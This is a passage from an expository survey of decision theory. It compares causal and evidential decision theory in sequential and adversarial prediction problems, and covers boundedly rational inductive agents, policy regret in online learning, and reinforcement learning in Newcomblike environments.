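|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that she was right | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet that she was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that she was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet that she was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose she is right 90% of the time. The agent knows in advance that, whatever it takes, it will then bet that she was right. If it starts out thinking the two possible contents are equally likely, CDT values taking one box at 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × (−125) = −25 and taking both at −15. A CDT agent therefore takes both, makes the bet, and loses $15 for certain, when another pair of choices would have earned $25 for certain. This version doesn't need a fee for avoiding a later choice. Ahmed, in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, concludes from such cases that CDT is wrong. CDT ignores what a choice indicates about things it does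 not cause, but once the agent has chosen, that evidence bears on its next decision. He blames the idea that agents have a special view of their own possible acts, in which connections that an observer can plainly see are invisible or irrelevant.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, gives a causalist answer to Ahmed's kind of case. It argues that agents control only their present choice and should treat their later acts like another person's. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. Spencer agrees that the two stages of the insurance problem can resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma between an earlier and a later self, and he finds both choices rational.

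He denies that this defence applies to the two rooms. If the agent thinks A and B equally likely to hold the $100, its earlier and later selves both give each box a causal score of 50, the envelope 40 and the first room 35. Both selves rate everything in the second room above the first room, yet the agent stays out of the second. The opt-out offer has the same structure. With even odds on B1 and B2, the buyer scores each box at $0.50, refusal at $0 and the fee at −$0.20 on both Monday and Tuesday, so a conflict between his earlier and later selves cannot explain why the buyer pays.

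EDT also does badly in some cases. Conitzer (2015) gives a Dutch book against EDT agents in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about someone who may be woken more than once without remembering it. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a case with successive choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and argues that for almost any two theories, some cases favour one and some favour the other. That counts against ranking theories by average winnings alone, but it doesn't make buying the box look any more reasonable.

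### Coins, suspicion and pessimism

The most natural objection is that the buyer should toss a coin. If the seller cannot foresee the result and fills the boxes as described, the buyer's box contains $3 at least half the time, and he makes at least 50 cents on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the better box. It permits a toss only when the boxes tie, and then it also permits him to choose the alphabetically first box, which a seller can predict.

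To counter the coin toss, Oesterheld and Conitzer first consider a seller who fills neither box if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. She may not know how the coin will land, but she can predict that he will toss one. He then gains nothing by tossing it, but if he thinks she probably expected a coin toss, he also thinks both boxes are probably empty, and under CDT he can refuse to buy. Their simplest remedy is a seller who watches him decide and empties both boxes if she sees him randomise. Tossing a coin now causes the loss of the money, so under CDT he should not do it. He picks a box without a coin, and the original argument applies.

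A buyer who insists on a ratifiable choice does no better against the first of these sellers. None of the three original options is ratifiable. For example, if he is sure he will refuse, he thinks both boxes are probably full and wants to buy one. Flipping a fair coin to pick a box would be ratifiable if the seller ignored randomising. But if she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise, a buyer who is sure he will flip the coin would rather refuse.

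The seller must be able to detect the randomising itself. Suppose she can only run the buyer's program twice beforehand, with fresh random numbers each time, and leaves both boxes empty if the two runs differ. The buyer then has a ratifiable mixture, in which he refuses about 53% of the time and buys each box about 24% of the time. Each box contains money with probability one third, so buying and refusing both have an expected payoff of zero, and neither party profits on average. Causalists and their critics had already disagreed, over a Death who punishes randomising, about whether a predictor who reads the probabilities directly is a fair opponent.

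Neal doubts that anyone could predict a CDT agent well enough in an unstable problem. He discusses Ahmed's original insurance problem and imagines a participant with a button that switches a display between "one box" and "two boxes". The choice showing when a hidden timer runs out is final. Each tentative choice makes the other look better, so the participant keeps pressing, and a stray thought about dinner can determine which choice is final. Neal thinks even 80% accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts in detail.

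The same reasoning would apply to a buyer who wavers between B1 and B2 until the last second. But it does not protect a buyer who acts on his first set of probabilities, as orthodox CDT allows, and the seller needs only to do better than 50%. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. If predictable agents could not count as following CDT, no deterministic program could follow it.

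Neal adds that a participant who might be the simulation can influence the prediction, and that CDT then gives sensible advice in the insurance problem. This argument does not work for the boxes. Suppose the buyer thinks he is equally likely to be real or simulated, and is sure that his counterpart will refuse. Buying a box gains $2 if he is real and changes nothing if he is simulated, so the expected gain is $1 and refusing still looks wrong. If he is sure that his counterpart will buy B1, he prefers B2.

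To refuse out of distrust, the buyer would have to suspect that the seller left both boxes empty. Doubting her accuracy is no help, because the causal formula doesn't use it. If he gives both being empty a probability of c, his better box still scores at least 1.5(1 − c) − 1, which is positive unless c is at least one third. An independent predictor with a good reputation could remove the suspicion that they are empty. The seller would not make the offer unless she expected to profit from whichever box he bought, but this is a reason to refuse only if he scores each box on the supposition that he buys it, as EDT does.

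Other defences keep the causal approach but make the buyer more cautious. Solomon argues that a risk-averse causalist can take the envelope in the Frustrater, and such a buyer might refuse the boxes too. The seller can respond by putting more money in them. At 75% accuracy she still profits on average with any amount below $4 per box, and at 95% with any amount below $20. The better she predicts, the more risk-averse a buyer must be to refuse all the offers she can profit from.

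Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different kind of caution, in which the buyer uses several sets of probabilities instead of one. Under one set B1 is probably empty, and under another B2 is. If he judges each option by the set that is worst for it, he refuses both boxes, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Borchert analyzes the Frustrater with such imprecise probabilities and thinks the same considerations apply to the Adversarial Offer. By reasoning this way, however, the buyer breaks a rule that any agent with a single set of probabilities obeys. Roughly speaking, bets on B1 and B2 are complementary, since one wins whenever the other loses, and at these prices such an agent always accepts at least one.

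### Schwarz on the sequential offer

Schwarz gives the most detailed causalist reply to the opt-out version in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He denies that CDT recommends buying a box, and objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer score the boxes with the beliefs the buyer has before deliberating. On the version of CDT Schwarz prefers, an agent can rationally choose only a ratifiable option. The buyer has none, so he should remain undecided.

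In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz distinguishes choosing an act, which involves forming an intention, from merely performing it. An undecided buyer will still do something, perhaps because some process below the level of reasoning picks a box for him, but he will not have chosen it. If the seller cannot foresee how this happens, the buyer makes a profit on average. The buyer then has no reason to pay the $0.20 on Monday, and he does better than an EDT agent, who refuses and gets nothing.

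No choice is stable if the seller can foresee it, and neither is indecision. Schwarz considers two possible verdicts. The first is that refusing is still better than buying, so the buyer refuses and has no reason to pay the fee. That is the right result, but it does not follow from the causal scores, because a buyer who is sure he will refuse expects to find money in both boxes. Refusing is better in conditional expectation, because people who buy lose 25 cents on average.

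The second verdict is that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option on Tuesday. A buyer who expects to take a box anyway should then pay the fee on Monday to avoid the purchase. Schwarz is unsure how bad this would be. He denies that CDT would have permitted a sure loss, since it never permitted the purchase that the fee avoids. But a theory that neither permits nor forbids the purchase does not protect the buyer from the seller.

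Schwarz finds a case by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the cycle, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a bill for $100 in the one after that. Suppose the agent has taken A. If it expects to keep A, it thinks B holds $100, so switching would net $40 and keeping A would net nothing. If it expects to switch, it thinks B is empty and A holds the bill, so switching would cost $60 and keeping A would cost $100. Either way switching looks $40 better, so the CDT agent pays. If the predictor is infallible, the CDT agent is certain to lose $60, while an EDT agent keeps its first box and breaks even.

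Here the agent cannot escape by staying undecided at the second stage, because switching is the stable choice there. Schwarz compares the case to Newcomb's problem. The predictor puts a bill in the first box if she expects the agent to switch and leaves that box empty if she expects the agent to keep it, so CDT agents face worse options from the start. Once the boxes are filled, switching saves the agent $40, but the bill is in the first box only because the predictor expected the agent to switch.

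## The Simplified Adversarial Offer: when no all-knowing maximiser can exist

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) simplifies the Adversarial Offer to a problem in which no agent can both know the value of every option and always take the best one. More knowledge is therefore not a general cure for losses like those of the buyer of the priced boxes, who did not know what the seller had predicted.

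In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a deterministic computer program (one that always gives the same output for the same problem) chooses between two options. Option a₀ pays 1/2 for certain. Option a₁ pays 1 if the same program, run on this problem, chooses a₀, and pays 0 otherwise. There is no price or second box, and a run of the program replaces the seller's forecast, so the forecast is always right.

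| | Program chooses a₀ | Program chooses a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Take a₀ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Take a₁ | 1 | 0 |

### The contradiction

Suppose a deterministic agent must choose between a₀ and a₁. It knows what each is worth and always takes the one worth more.

If the agent chooses a₀, the payoff rule makes a₁ worth 1. The agent knows this and knows that a₀ is worth 1/2, so it chooses a₁. This contradicts the assumption that it chooses a₀.

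If the agent chooses a₁, the payoff rule makes a₁ worth 0. The agent knows this too, and a₀ is still worth 1/2, so it chooses a₀, which contradicts the assumption that it chooses a₁.

The two options are never worth the same, so a tie can't resolve the contradiction, and no such agent exists. The proof holds however fast the agent is and however much memory it has. Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, assumes an all-knowing agent of this kind, so no deterministic agent can follow it here. Oesterheld and colleagues liken the result to the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). They concede that the offer is extreme and unrealistic, but they think ordinary strategic games have the same features, since each player tries to predict the other and may gain by making the other's prediction wrong.

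No agent can get the payoff of 1, because it would have to take a₁ while its program chose a₀, and an agent always takes the action its program chooses. It can only earn 1/2 or 0.

The proof depends on calculating the worth of a₁ with the program's actual output held fixed, as a causal expectation does. If a₁ is instead worth whatever the agent would receive by taking it, then a₁ is worth 0 in every case, and the agent can take a₀ without contradicting itself. EDT and FDT both try to calculate this second value, but neither has a secure way to do so, because EDT runs into its zero-by-zero problem and FDT lacks a theory of counterfactuals.

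A programmer who stands outside the problem doesn't have this trouble. She compares a program that returns a₀, which earns 1/2, with one that returns a₁, which earns 0, and installs the better one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his co-workers used this kind of comparison to build a theory of "bounded optimality", in which a program is boundedly optimal if it is the best program that a given machine could run. Oesterheld and colleagues object that the best program is generally hard to find, and that the paradox can return if somebody predicts what the programmer will do.

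The result also depends on the agent being deterministic. If the agent chooses a₀ with probability p, and the payoff rule uses a separate run of the program with fresh random numbers, then a₁ is worth p on average. At p = 1/2 both options are worth 1/2, and an agent that knows this has no reason to prefer either one. It earns 1/2 on average, the same as if it always took a₀. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that real programs can almost always randomise like this, because an adversary with the source code would still need the machine's exact internal state and every input it receives, such as video streams, to predict its choice. They still dislike a theory of rational choice that works only because agents without a random device happen to be rare.

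### Doubt about one's own choice is not enough

The contradiction assumes that the agent knows for certain what it will do, although a real agent can always suspect a last-minute fault in its own circuits. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a related result without that assumption, for agents that give every option some probability.

Hoang divides the agent into an epistemic system, which forms beliefs, and a decision system, which acts. The agent must pick one of n closed boxes. A predictor knows the epistemic system's beliefs, including the probability it assigns to the agent picking each box. The predictor goes through the boxes in order, puts a reward of 1 in the first one whose probability is no more than 1/n, and leaves the others empty. Such a box always exists, because n probabilities that add up to 1 can't all exceed 1/n.

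Suppose there are two boxes and the agent assigns probability 0.7 to picking the left one. The reward is then in the right box. The epistemic system knows the predictor's rule, so it can infer this and gives a 0.7 probability that the agent is about to pick the wrong box. With ten boxes, that probability is at least 0.9.

The decision system could try to take whichever box the epistemic system has identified as full. But an epistemic system that accounted for this policy would assign a high probability to taking that box, so the predictor would have put the reward in a different one. The result also holds if the agent is only nearly sure that the predictor knows its beliefs, though the bound of 1 − 1/n then falls slightly.

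The theorem does not apply to AIXI because Hutter's framework does not let the environment base rewards on the probability AIXI assigns to its own actions. Hoang concludes that a decision algorithm can choose the counterfactually best action in some problems, but that no algorithm does so in all of them.

In Hoang's problem, an agent with accurate beliefs about itself can win at most one time in n, however it reasons. But the Simplified Adversarial Offer includes an option that reliably yields 1/2, and a good theory should lead the agent to take it.

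### Learning only from rewards received

The contradiction came from the value of a₁ to an agent that doesn't take it, which the agent can never check. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows how badly this can mislead an agent that takes its expectations from the betting market of logical induction. A wealthy trader can bet that a certain action would turn out badly, on terms that cancel the bet if the agent doesn't take that action. The agent then avoids the action, so the trader gets its money back and can place the same bet next time. The market never corrects the false belief, because the trader never loses money on it.

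Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, proposed learning without such beliefs. The agent repeats actions that were followed by high rewards in similar situations, a principle psychologists call the law of effect. Oesterheld shows that this procedure leads to EDT's choices in Newcomb-like problems. An agent that learned this way in repeated Simplified Adversarial Offers would find that a₀ had always yielded 1/2 and a₁ always 0.

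The 2023 theory builds on the same idea, and its agents are boundedly rational inductive agents, or BRIAs. A BRIA faces an endless series of decision problems, each a finite set of options. In round t it takes one option and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory does not define the reward that any other option would have given.

Each round the agent also states an estimate eₜ, between 0 and 1, of the reward it is about to get. It measures itself against a collection of hypotheses, which are programs that each output an option and a number every round. Oesterheld and colleagues call the option the hypothesis's recommendation and the number its promise, hₜ. The collection can hold any programs the agent is willing to consider, such as all those of up to 8 megabytes, but they usually take all programs that run within some time limit.

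A BRIA must meet two requirements. One is that it does not overestimate, which means that in the long run its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards:

(1/T) · Σₜ (eₜ − rₜ) ≤ 0 in the limit, summing over rounds 1 to T

The other, coverage, concerns the hypotheses that offer more than the agent expects to get. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the promise hₜ is higher than the estimate eₜ. If it keeps doing so, it needs evidence against the hypothesis, and that evidence can come only from rounds in which it took the recommended option. A test set M is a set of such rounds. The hypothesis's empirical record up to round T is the total by which rewards in the test set exceeded promises:

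record = Σ (rₜ − hₜ), summing over the rounds in M up to T

The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or if the record tends to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. A BRIA covers every hypothesis in its collection.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. An agent that always takes a₁ and estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis, so it covers them all however badly it chooses. An agent that meets both must receive at least as much reward as it estimates, and it can estimate less than a hypothesis promises only if following that hypothesis has yielded less than promised.

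The promises fix a weakness in the plain law of effect. Suppose an agent chooses a number each day and receives it as its reward. On odd days the options are 0.3 and 0.4, and on even days 0.6 and 0.9. The agent compares the policy "take the largest number" with a worse rival, "take the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest if none is above 1/2". If it tries the first policy only on odd days and the rival only on even days, the first earns 0.4 a day and the rival 0.6. Under the law of effect, the agent then favours the rival, although the first policy would have earned 0.9 on even days. A BRIA can't keep making this mistake forever. The hypothesis "take the largest number and expect exactly that" has a record of zero on any set of days, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it repeatedly.

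### The criterion on repeated offers

If the agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer every round, it gets a reward of 1/2 each time it takes a₀ and 0 each time it takes a₁.

Whenever the agent follows the hypothesis "take a₀, expect 1/2", the reward equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record is zero on every test set and can't fall towards minus infinity. The agent may therefore reject it only finitely many times, and from some round on the agent's estimate is always at least 1/2. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its long-run average reward must also be at least 1/2. If it takes a₁ in a fraction f of the rounds, its average reward is (1 − f)/2, so f must tend to zero and the agent takes a₀ with limiting frequency 1.

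Once the agent's estimate has settled near 1/2, the hypothesis "take a₁, expect 1" always predicts more than that estimate, so the agent has to test it now and then. Each test earns 0 instead of the predicted 1. The hypothesis's record therefore falls by 1 with each test, without limit, which gives the agent enough evidence to keep rejecting it.

Oesterheld and colleagues judge a hypothesis by what the agent received when it followed the hypothesis. No deterministic agent ever receives the 1 that the payoff rule assigns to a₁ when the agent takes a₀. A causalist may object that a₁ is still worth 1 in that case, even if the theory leaves this number out. Oesterheld and colleagues can accept that the payoff rule yields a 1, because their criterion uses only payoffs the agent received.

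### An auction that meets the criterion

Unlike the all-knowing maximiser, a BRIA can exist, and Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build one. Each hypothesis has an account. In each round's auction, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its balance if that is lower. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and adopts the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses money and, with it, the ability to outbid others.

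Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n · i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Over all rounds, each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity, so even one with a terrible record can eventually afford another test. But the total paid out per round shrinks to zero, and because the allowances limit how far the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards, the average overestimate also shrinks to zero.

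Suppose the auction contains only the two hypotheses above, with "take a₀, expect 1/2" as number 1 and "take a₁, expect 1" as number 2. The first pays 1/2 for each win and gets 1/2 back. The second must save a little more than 1/2 to win, and it loses that amount each time it does. Its allowance in round n is 1/(4n), so after winning in round n it cannot afford to win again until about round 7.4n. In a million rounds it wins about seven times.

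The full construction handles infinitely many hypotheses but runs only finitely many in each round. It takes slightly more computing time than the hypotheses do, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is unavoidable. If a hypothesis had time to run the agent's own program, it could recommend an option that the agent was not about to take and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then reject the hypothesis forever without testing it. So except in trivial cases, such as when the agent rarely has more than one option, a BRIA must be able to do computations that no hypothesis it covers can do.

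### Guarantees, random payoffs and games

The argument for a₀ generalises. Suppose that in every round some option is sure to yield a reward of at least Lₜ if the agent takes it, and that a program in the collection can identify that option and compute Lₜ. Then a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ. Its record can never be negative, so the agent's estimate must be at least Lₜ in all but finitely many rounds. Because a BRIA can't overestimate its rewards on average in the long run, its average reward must also be at least the average of Lₜ.

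This protects a BRIA from long-run exploitation. If a seller repeatedly offers it the priced boxes, it can always refuse and lose nothing, so its average loss shrinks to zero. It also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor always foresees its choice, because one-boxing then always pays $1,000,000. Oesterheld and colleagues say that BRIAs generally make the same choices as EDT in simple problems of this kind. They know of no formal account in the literature of how an EDT agent should arrive at its conditional probabilities in Newcomb-like problems. A BRIA learns its estimates from experience instead of using those probabilities.

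A similar theorem covers options with random payoffs. If the option's payoffs are independent draws with means μₜ that a hypothesis can compute, a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of those means. The proof uses a hypothesis whose promised reward is μₜ − ε, slightly less than the mean. Over many tests, its record rises by about ε per test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. This works for every ε above zero.

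The theorem extends to payoffs that only look random to an agent with limited computing power. Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known sum xₜ or the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. The only option Bayesian decision theory offers is to calculate the digit, which soon becomes infeasible. A BRIA learns to take the digit when xₜ is below 1/2 and the known sum when xₜ is above 1/2. This requires that nobody with the agent's computing resources can pick out in advance a set of rounds in which the digits average anything other than 1/2. Otherwise the agent's tests might fall on unlucky digits. The theorem is the counterpart for choices of logical induction, which gives an agent sensible probabilities for such digits.

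The last main result concerns two BRIAs that play the same game against each other every round. A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed action, whatever the other player does. By the theorem on guaranteed payoffs, each BRIA gets at least its security level on average in the long run. Conversely, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their security levels, some pair of BRIAs will settle arbitrarily close to it. Game theorists call results of this form folk theorems.

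In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. (Dividing all payoffs by 3 brings them into the required range.) Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate because mutual cooperation gives each more than the security level of 1. In one such pair, both players always estimate 1.5 and cooperate in most rounds. In a small share of rounds, which they select together by a random or pseudo-random process, one player tests an action while the other defects. A player testing the hypothesis "defect, expect 3" therefore gets only 1, and the hypothesis's record falls by 2 with each test. Cooperation here doesn't depend on the threat of later retaliation, since a BRIA aims only at the current round's reward. Learning rules that minimise regret, a measure based on what other actions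 would have earned, end up defecting in this game.

The theorem shows only that BRIAs can cooperate, not that they will. It also allows a pair that cooperates in one round out of ten and defects in the rest, for an average of 1.1 each. The cooperative pair also relies on coordinated tests. The hypothesis "cooperate, expect 2" is correct in almost every round, yet both players reject it throughout, because they test it only when the other player is defecting and cooperating earns 0. The definition of coverage permits this because it requires a test set on which the hypothesis fails, but doesn't require that set to be representative.

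### Short sight and the cost of testing

All of these results describe averages over an endless series of rounds. A BRIA may take a₁ in each of its first million rounds and still satisfy the criterion, and the criterion doesn't determine what an agent should do if it will face the Simplified Adversarial Offer only once. This is a significant limitation, since the original contradiction arises in a single choice. Oesterheld and colleagues defend it by arguing that no theory could specify how bounded agents should best use their computing time on any given problem, or at what odds they should bet today on an unproved conjecture in mathematics. They require only that an agent eventually learn. Even this weaker criterion has been useful elsewhere. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* uses BRIAs to drop the assumption of omniscience from a theorem about when an agent keeps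 its own decision rule.

A BRIA's focus on the current round can lower its average reward. Suppose that on odd days an agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and a sure 0.6. On even days it has only one option, which yields 0.9 if it took the 0.5 the day before and 0.1 if it took the 0.6. The theorem on guaranteed payoffs implies that a BRIA must take the 0.6 almost every time, so it averages 0.35 a day instead of the 0.7 it could have averaged. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an auction in which hypotheses bid for bundles of decisions could optimise across rounds, but they do not develop one.

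In repeated Simplified Adversarial Offers, the auction makes tests of a₁ so rare that the average reward lost to them goes to zero. But the agent never stops testing, and a low average loss matters little if one test can do irreparable harm. Garrabrant raises this objection to a simpler method, in which an agent takes every action with some small probability to learn its effects. A BRIA faces the same danger when it must repeatedly try an action because some hypothesis assigns it a high reward. The setting can't represent an action that destroys the agent, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the series of decisions always continues.

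Garrabrant considers a further objection more serious, which is that taking an action as an experiment can have different results from taking it as a matter of course. In his example, an agent chooses between $5 and $10, and also gets a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows only as much as the agent does and can't tell when the agent will experiment. The prediction is therefore the same whichever bill the agent takes in an experiment, so the $10 always looks $5 better. The agent ends up taking the $10 almost every time and misses the large reward.

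BRIAs are open to the same problem. Suppose a BRIA usually takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor can't foresee its tests. When it tests the hypothesis "take both boxes, expect $1,001,000", the predictor has expected one-boxing and filled the opaque box, so the agent gets the full $1,001,000. The agent can't keep rejecting a hypothesis that keeps passing its tests, so it can't settle on one-boxing. It learns to one-box only if the predictor foresees its tests as well as its ordinary choices. The Simplified Adversarial Offer meets this condition by definition, because its payoff rule runs the agent's whole program, including the tests.

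## Learning agents whose environment predicts them

The bounded agents described by Oesterheld and colleagues learn only from rewards they have received. Most other theories of repeated choice evaluate a learner by comparing its rewards with those it would have received from the actions it didn't take. That comparison becomes hard to interpret when the environment predicts the learner.

Suppose a learner chooses between actions A and B in each of T rounds. Before each choice, an adversary puts $1 on one of the actions, and after choosing, the learner sees where the dollar was. An obvious method, which computer scientists call "follow the leader", is to take whichever action has had more money on it so far. Hartline (2026) notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that this rule is optimal when every round's payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution. But the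 rule is deterministic, so an adversary who knows it can predict each choice and put the dollar on the other action, and the learner earns nothing in T rounds.

The same can happen to any deterministic learner. The adversary places T dollars in total, all on actions the learner does not take, so at least one action has T/2 or more on it. If a learner took A in 60 of 100 rounds and B in 40, then B had $60 on it, and it looks as if always taking B would have earned that $60.

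A learner that randomises can do much better, provided the adversary can predict only its probabilities. If it takes A with probability p, the adversary does most harm by putting the dollar on the less likely action, so the learner expects p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A fair coin gives it an expected 50 cents a round, or T/2 in total, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case, as *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) points out. Hedge, a standard randomising method, gives higher probability to actions that have paid more so far. By Hartline's bound, its expected earnings over 10,000 rounds are at most about $167 below what the better fixed action appears to have earned, which is at least $5,000, so it expects at least about $4,833. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) adds that if the adversary knows the random draws in advance, the learner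 is no better off than a deterministic one. Likewise, free randomising could save the man in Damascus only if the draws can't be known in advance.

### What ordinary regret holds fixed

The shortfall against the best fixed action is the learner's regret. Let uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the payoff in round t, which may depend on the learner's earlier actions as well as its present one. Ordinary regret is

R = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

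and a "no-regret" learner is one whose R/T shrinks to zero or below. In the first sum, the learner takes action a in every round, but the adversary goes on reacting to what the learner really did. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this could only happen if the learner somehow played its alternative actions in secret. They also point out that a learner can get a low R by making the alternatives look bad. If some action provokes the adversary into paying nothing for anything in the next round, a learner that keeps repeating it has almost no regret and almost no money.

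Their replacement, policy regret, lets the adversary respond to the alternative:

P = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

An adversary might expect the learner to repeat its last action and put the dollar on the other one. A learner that always takes A then earns nothing after the first round. Its ordinary regret is close to T, because B had the dollar nearly every time. But its policy regret is close to zero, because a learner that always took B would have found the dollar on A. Policy regret is also incomplete here, since it compares the learner only with constant play. A learner that alternated between A and B would have collected almost every dollar.

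The significance of the $60 on B in the opening game depends on how the adversary made the predictions. An adversary who watches for habits would have foreseen constant B and paid it nothing. But *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes an adversary who knows what a deterministic algorithm will do and fixes all the payoffs beforehand. Anyone who took B throughout against that fixed list would collect $60. The learner's own program could not take B throughout, and a program that did would have faced a different list. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, with a list of payoffs in place of the opaque box. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) settles it by definition, comparing the learner with the best fixed policy under the responses that policy would have induced.

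*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that a learner sometimes cannot have both low policy regret and low ordinary regret. In its example, an action pays 1/2 if it repeats the previous two, and 1 if the previous two were the same and it differs from them. If the previous two differed, every action pays nothing. Always taking A earns T/2 over T rounds, and no strategy has a higher average. But B would have paid 1 in every round, so ordinary regret grows as T/2. Ordinary regret stays low only if the previous two actions differ most of the time, which means the learner usually earns nothing. The conflict disappears when the other party is a player pursuing its own interests with a no-regret method that reacts only gradually to changes in play.

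### Adversaries with long and short memories

Policy regret is a more sensible measure, but no learner can guarantee that it will be low. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with a simple adversary. Suppose the learner's first action is A with some probability p above zero. From the second round on, the adversary pays $1 a round whatever the learner does, unless its first action was A, in which case the adversary pays nothing. Always taking B would have earned $1 every round, so over T rounds the learner loses about pT dollars on average. If there are only two actions, the learner takes one of them first with probability at least 1/2, and the adversary can punish that one. Ordinary regret is zero throughout, because after the first round the learner's current action doesn't affect its payoff.

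The learner has no chance to recover from its first choice. If the adversary remembers only the last m actions, it does. Arora, Dekel and Tewari take any method with low ordinary regret and make it repeat each action for a batch of τ rounds, then report the batch's average payoff to the method as if it came from one round. Only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect the previous action. In the rest, the adversary is responding to the action the learner is testing. If the original method has regret at most R(J) after J rounds, the batched version has policy regret of at most

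τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the share of contaminated rounds but leave fewer batches to learn from. With the best batch length, Exp3, a relative of Hedge that sees only the payoff of the action it took, has policy regret that grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds. With two actions, a memory of one and a million rounds, the batches are about 47 rounds long and the average policy regret per round is at most about 4.3% of the maximum payoff.

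Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) later proved in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* that, if payoffs may drift slowly over time, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Against an adversary who ignores past actions, regret need only grow as the square root of T.

### Newcomblike decision processes

Batches help only if the environment reacts to actions it has seen. A predictor who reads the learner's program reacts to its policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies standard learning algorithms in that setting. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, normally models the environment as a Markov decision process, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the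 next state and the reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, the policy also affects these probabilities.

The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose it chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, and careful driving does better because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But once such cars are common and everyone knows they are careful, people cut them off, and careful driving is worth less than it was when the car chose at random.

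The learners in question are value-based. They keep an estimate of the reward that follows each action in each state, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes test the others. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box 10 or nothing. If the learner one-boxes with probability x, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x, but she cannot foresee the individual choice. The average rewards are

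q(one box) = 10x

q(two boxes) = 10x + 5

A learner that one-boxes 90% of the time gets 9 on average when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both, so it starts to two-box more often. By the time it one-boxes only 10% of the time, the averages have fallen to 1 and 6, and two-boxing still looks better by 5. It ends up two-boxing every time and getting 5, although always one-boxing would get it 10.

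The agent's estimates are accurate at every stage, but it credits rewards to single actions, while the content of the box depends on the whole policy. As with a BRIA whose tests the predictor can't foresee, two-boxing keeps passing its tests. Two-boxing more often lowers both averages, but only later.

Bell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, in which every action the learner still takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. They assume that the learner almost always takes its top-rated action in the long run, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If an untaken action were better under the final policy, the learner would come to rate it higher and would change its policy. When rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy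 exists.

A ratifiable policy can be very bad. In another example from the same paper, action 1 gives a reward of 1 − 100(x − 1/2)² and action 2 gives 1 less, where x is the probability of taking action 1. The best policy mixes the two almost evenly, at x = 0.505, and averages about 0.5. But action 1 is always better than action 2, so the only ratifiable policy takes it every time and gets −24.

If a learner stops exploring, the theorem requires only that all the actions it still takes yield equal rewards, which is trivially true if it takes just one. Such a learner may keep one-boxing because it no longer collects evidence for two-boxing. Exploration usually helps a learner avoid bad habits, but here it can lead the learner to give up the good habit of one-boxing.

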